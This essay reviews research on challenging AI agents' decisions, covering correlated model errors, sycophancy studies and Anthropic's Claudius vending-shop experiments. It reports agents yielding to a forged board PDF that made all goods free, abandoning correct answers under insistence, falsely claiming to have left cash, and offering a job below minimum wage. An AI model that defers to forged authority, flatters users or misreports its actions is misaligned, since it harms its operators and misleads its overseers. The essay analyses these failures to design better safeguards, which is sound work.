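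According to Thomson, Ball's colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for his view and let his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Ball meant what he said, so insincerity can't explain why he failed. The role itself may have weakened his objections, as it did in Nemeth's second experiment. But this is one former official's account, and Johnson may have considered Ball's arguments seriously and still disagreed.

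People usually summarise Janis's advice as having a different person play devil's advocate at each meeting. He also recommended a "second-chance" meeting after a preliminary decision, so members could raise remaining doubts. That meeting could backfire with AI agents. Shu's judges became far more unanimous when they simply took a second look, so the meeting would need new evidence or a fresh critic.

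AI agents that start each task afresh can't tire of a critic over months, as Ball's colleagues could. But within a long task, they may be able to read every earlier objection and the reply that disposed of it, and could learn that a polite answer is enough. A supervisor can check for this by counting how many objections led an agent to run a test, open a document or change a plan. If ten in a row have produced only thanks, an eleventh from the same critic is unlikely to do more, and the supervisor would do better to check one of the disputed facts.

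## What a human challenger adds that an AI may not

A person may know facts that nobody has mentioned in the conversation, make different mistakes from the models, have standing that gives their objections more weight with agents, and take responsibility for the result. Software can do some of a challenger's work and costs far less: a search tool can look up a disputed price, a script can send an objection every ten rounds, and another model can write a fresh objection to each answer. A person can also be sincere, but that may not affect agents, which receive only the words. The experiments on sincere and assigned dissent used human listeners.

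### Facts from outside the conversation

The onion contract in Anthropic's shop began when an engineer asked Claudius about buying "a large amount of onions in January for a price locked in now". Seymour Cash researched two wholesale suppliers, found a price of 50 to 80 cents a pound at one of them, and proposed to fix 65 cents for 400 pounds, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the fixed price. If the price had risen to 80 cents, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. The shop was betting on the price of onions, since it would never have handled any.

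Cash had found out what onions cost, but neither agent asked whether the deal was legal. Anthropic reports that Cash cancelled the plan only after another staff member mentioned the Onion Futures Act.

The law was public and Claudius could search the web, so the agents could have found this fact if something had prompted them to look for it. A script could have prompted them with a rule such as "before agreeing to a contract, search for laws that restrict it". But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the next problem may fall outside it. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A rule written to prevent the onion problem might not have covered a job offer. A model told to look for legal problems of any kind might have caught both problems, though Anthropic doesn't report trying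 this.

The staff also had an advantage that a single supervisor would lack, because many employees dealt with the shop and only one of them had to know about an obscure law from 1958.

Agents also lack some facts because nobody has recorded them. In late 2025 Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the shop. The machine had no sensors, so Claudius depended on the journalist Joanna Stern to log what was inside. Stern's article, which To Vima republished, describes a colleague searching for cash beside the machine because Claudius had claimed to have left it there. A person could see at once that there was no cash, though a camera connected to the agent might have shown it the same thing.

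### Mistakes that models share

A second model can look for problems that no rule covers, but it may overlook the same ones as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

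Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for models from the same company. They then used one model's answers to grade the other models. This method accepted wrong answers whenever the grading model had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models. It also rejected right answers to questions the grading model had got wrong. An AI critic could likewise approve a shared error or object to an agent that was right.

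The nine judges that Kohli tested were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong about the same 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.9 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, applied Kohli's formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts and got 2.6 votes.

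Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the correlation, since accurate models would all be marked wrong where the key is wrong.

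An AI dissenter can also make different mistakes from other AIs. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because the small models' errors were mostly unrelated to the large ones'. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. The mixed panel's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A coin toss would also make independent errors, so independence helps only if the voter is right often enough.

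Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people, because the majority of 100 people defined the right answer. A mistake that most people make would therefore have counted as correct.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what one person could add. If a person's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with those of GPT, Claude and Grok, the average correlation among the four voters is 0.33, and together they are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.33), or about 2.0 votes. A fourth model as similar to the others as they are to each other would bring the panel to only 1.5. The 0.1 is invented, and it would be too low for a person who had already read the agents' explanations and found them convincing.

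People may be especially easily persuaded by a model that has been useful before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with a human or AI adviser who tried to persuade them. A record of being helpful made the AI more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. Being right gave human advisers the clearest advantage. A supervisor used to good work from the agents would therefore do well to write down an answer before reading theirs.

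### Do agents defer to people?

The other agents also have to take an objection seriously. The catfish agent was sometimes right and still lost the argument, and other AI advocates dropped their assigned role. Models do give way to people, or at least to messages that seem to come from people, though often without good reason.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, for example by mentioning worry about a performance review while asking for help justifying manipulated test data. Depending on the model, 26 to 64% of 390 conversations contained a sycophantic failure, such as undue praise or one-sided use of evidence. On average, the models abandoned a well-supported position in 33% of the conversations just because the user insisted.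 Ordinary users would see such failures less often, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

But when the user produced good evidence, every model changed its view. An instruction to put accuracy first also reduced every model's failures, with GPT-6 Astra's rate falling from 27% to 3%. The instruction made most models colder towards upset users, but this would matter little if it applied only to messages between agents. A person with evidence may therefore not need much standing, and a developer can make agents less deferential without making them ignore evidence.

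Deference does harm only when people object to correct answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", but that figure doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes. Lee (2026) counted both in *Room to Reconsider*. Four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The message was always the same and contained no information about the answer.

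With room for a reply of several hundred words, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. It had started with 66% right, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When it had room for only about 70 words, it corrected far fewer mistakes, and its accuracy did not improve. Lee gives a simple formula for the result:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

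The objection helps if a, the share of answers that were right at first, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. This threshold is 76% for Qwen3-4B on these questions. If a model started with 90% right and had the same two rates, the objection would lower its accuracy by about 8 points. But the rates change with the task. On an easier test, where Qwen3-4B started with 86% right, it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and gained 3.9 points.

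The gains may owe little to the objection. Lee's models had to give their first answer without reasoning and could write out their reasoning only after the challenge, so a neutral request to think again might have worked as well. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers, so a concession is a poor sign that an agent has changed its answer.

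Software supplied the objections in both experiments, so the standing of a user evidently doesn't depend on a person being there. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that a label can also confer standing. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and added, for instance, that nine experts had all answered "no". In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. All of these respondents were invented, and the answer attributed to them was wrong half the time.

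On questions about a short text, the models were wrong 10 to 12% of the time on their own. They were wrong 16% of the time when nine other language models had supposedly given the wrong answer, and 36.5% of the time when nine experts had. Friends had about as much influence as language models. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models rarely changed their original answer, but 91% of their changes were towards the expert. When a friend and a language model disagreed, only 40% of the changes were towards the friend. So these models deferred to claimed expertise and gave people no extra weight just for being human.

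Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Label Over Logic?*, where they labelled arguments instead of bare answers. They asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. On a five-point scale, people gave the faulty comments 3.35 if the label named a human author and 2.53 if it named an AI. The models' ratings hardly depended on the label. The labels didn't present any author as an expert, which may explain the different result. A label may also matter less once a model has an argument to examine. If so, a challenger who gives reasons would need less authority.

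### Invented board papers

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal exploited the agents' deference. The first version of the newsroom shop had only Claudius, running on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules with a few users, but gave way once nearly 70 journalists had joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

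Anthropic's second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash as a manager. Cash ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused requests for lower prices. Then Long produced a PDF saying the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's staff. She added notes of an invented board meeting where the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash. The two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again.

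Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its rules because the long conversation had filled the model's working memory. They also said this version had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers to the public. But neither explanation accounts for a more general problem. The person who named the onion law and the person who invented the board meeting each told two agents that an authority had forbidden their plan, and both times the agents gave in. Anthropic doesn't mention either agent looking up the onion law, so an invented law might have worked just as well.

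A second agent didn't help, because Cash heard about the board from Claudius and had no separate way to check. A better safeguard would be for the system to accept a change to the rules only from an account with permission to make it, and to treat everything else as a claim to check. The onion objection would still hold up, since a search would have confirmed that the law exists. The board papers would fail the check if the agents or their software had a trustworthy record of who was on the board.

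### Who leads a mixed group

People could also join the agents as ordinary members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied who influences whom in such mixed groups. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which everyone saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each round, the computer paired the players at random. Each player described the figure in one sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Players earned more for higher scores, so they gained by settling on a shared description. They knew that some of the others might be AI agents, but not how many.

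Chen and colleagues varied the proportion of agents and measured how similar the descriptions were in the last round:

| Agents in the group | People | Final similarity | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 | People |

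Groups converged about as strongly whether they had few or many agents, but on different kinds of description. When agents made up 12.5% of a group, its shared words included "rabbit" and "sit". At 75%, they were words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people said they agreed less with the final description. The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, which probably explains much of the agents' influence.

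In the groups with a lower proportion of agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. With 75% agents this reluctance disappeared, but only six people took part at that proportion. Judging by the numbers of participants, Chen and colleagues ran one group at each proportion, so some of the differences may reflect the particular people in each group. All the agents ran on models from a single family, and with 33.3% agents, switching to a smaller model raised the final similarity from 0.53 to 0.73.

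The figure had no correct description, so the experiment can't show whether people would also follow agents into a false consensus. It does suggest that a person who joins as an ordinary member of a group made up mostly of agents may adopt the group's way of seeing the problem. Chen and colleagues propose using a moderate proportion of agents to delay premature agreement in brainstorming. That might keep several ideas under consideration, but a group can fail to agree without anyone checking those ideas. A person meant to challenge the agents would probably do better to stay out of the discussion until they have an objection.

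### Who answers for the result

Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Software could enforce a spending limit or hold an order until a second model approved it. But if the order turns out badly, a model has no money to repay the loss and no job to lose.

Agents can also refer a decision to each other without anyone taking responsibility for it. When a staff member told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security officer, Claudius replied that the offer "would need CEO approval anyway". The CEO was Cash, a copy of the same model. Another time, Claudius misunderstood a vote on the CEO's name and announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual CEO. The people running the project had to take back control and return the job to Cash. They could do this without persuading the agents because they had power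 over the system.

Being responsible doesn't necessarily make someone a better critic. A supervisor who must answer for the agents' work might start defending it, like the moderately confident groups that looked mainly for information supporting their decision when they expected to have to justify it. It may help to have supervisors write down the best case against a decision before they approve it, and to give them enough time for this.

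### An experiment that would settle it

Responsibility depends on how people organise the work, but an experiment could show whether a person's facts, judgment and standing improve agents' decisions. Researchers could take 300 questions with known answers on which a group of agents has agreed, wrongly in half the cases. For each question, they would collect one objection from a person who had read the agents' work, one from a fixed script and one from a model, without revealing whether the agents were right. They would present each objection to the agents three times, labelled once as coming from a person, once from a script and once from a model, whatever its true source. They would then measure the share of the agents' decisions that were correct.

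This experiment requires 2,700 runs, plus 300 in which the agents only take a second look. Writing the 300 human objections is manageable, since at ten minutes each they take 50 hours. If objections labeled "person" changed more answers regardless of who wrote them, the agents would be deferring to the label, and a script could use it to get the same deference. The cases in which the agents started out right would show how much harm this deference does. If objections written by people led to more correct decisions under every label, the content of those objections would be contributing something. A further version should let each objector reply to the agents, because a person who understands the problem can answer a rebuttal that a script didn't anticipate.

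Researchers have run several parts of this experiment separately. One that crossed the true source with the label is *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), but its readers were people. They trusted text from a language model more than text from human professionals, yet trusted either kind more when the label named a human professional. Together with the experiments described above, it covers the following:

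| Experiment | Listeners | What varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and Tiganj | Models | Label, and whether the stated answer was right; no arguments | Correct answers |
| Lee | Models | Length of reply, with one scripted objection to right and wrong answers | Correct answers |
| Nahar and colleagues | People and models | Label, and whether the argument was sound | Ratings of logic |
| *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* | People | True source and label | Trust |
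| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | People | Human or AI adviser, right or wrong | Persuasion |

None of these experiments had real people object to the work of AI agents. The models also answered one at a time, so no other agents had already agreed with them. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how often the same group of agents decides correctly after objections from a person, a script and a model.
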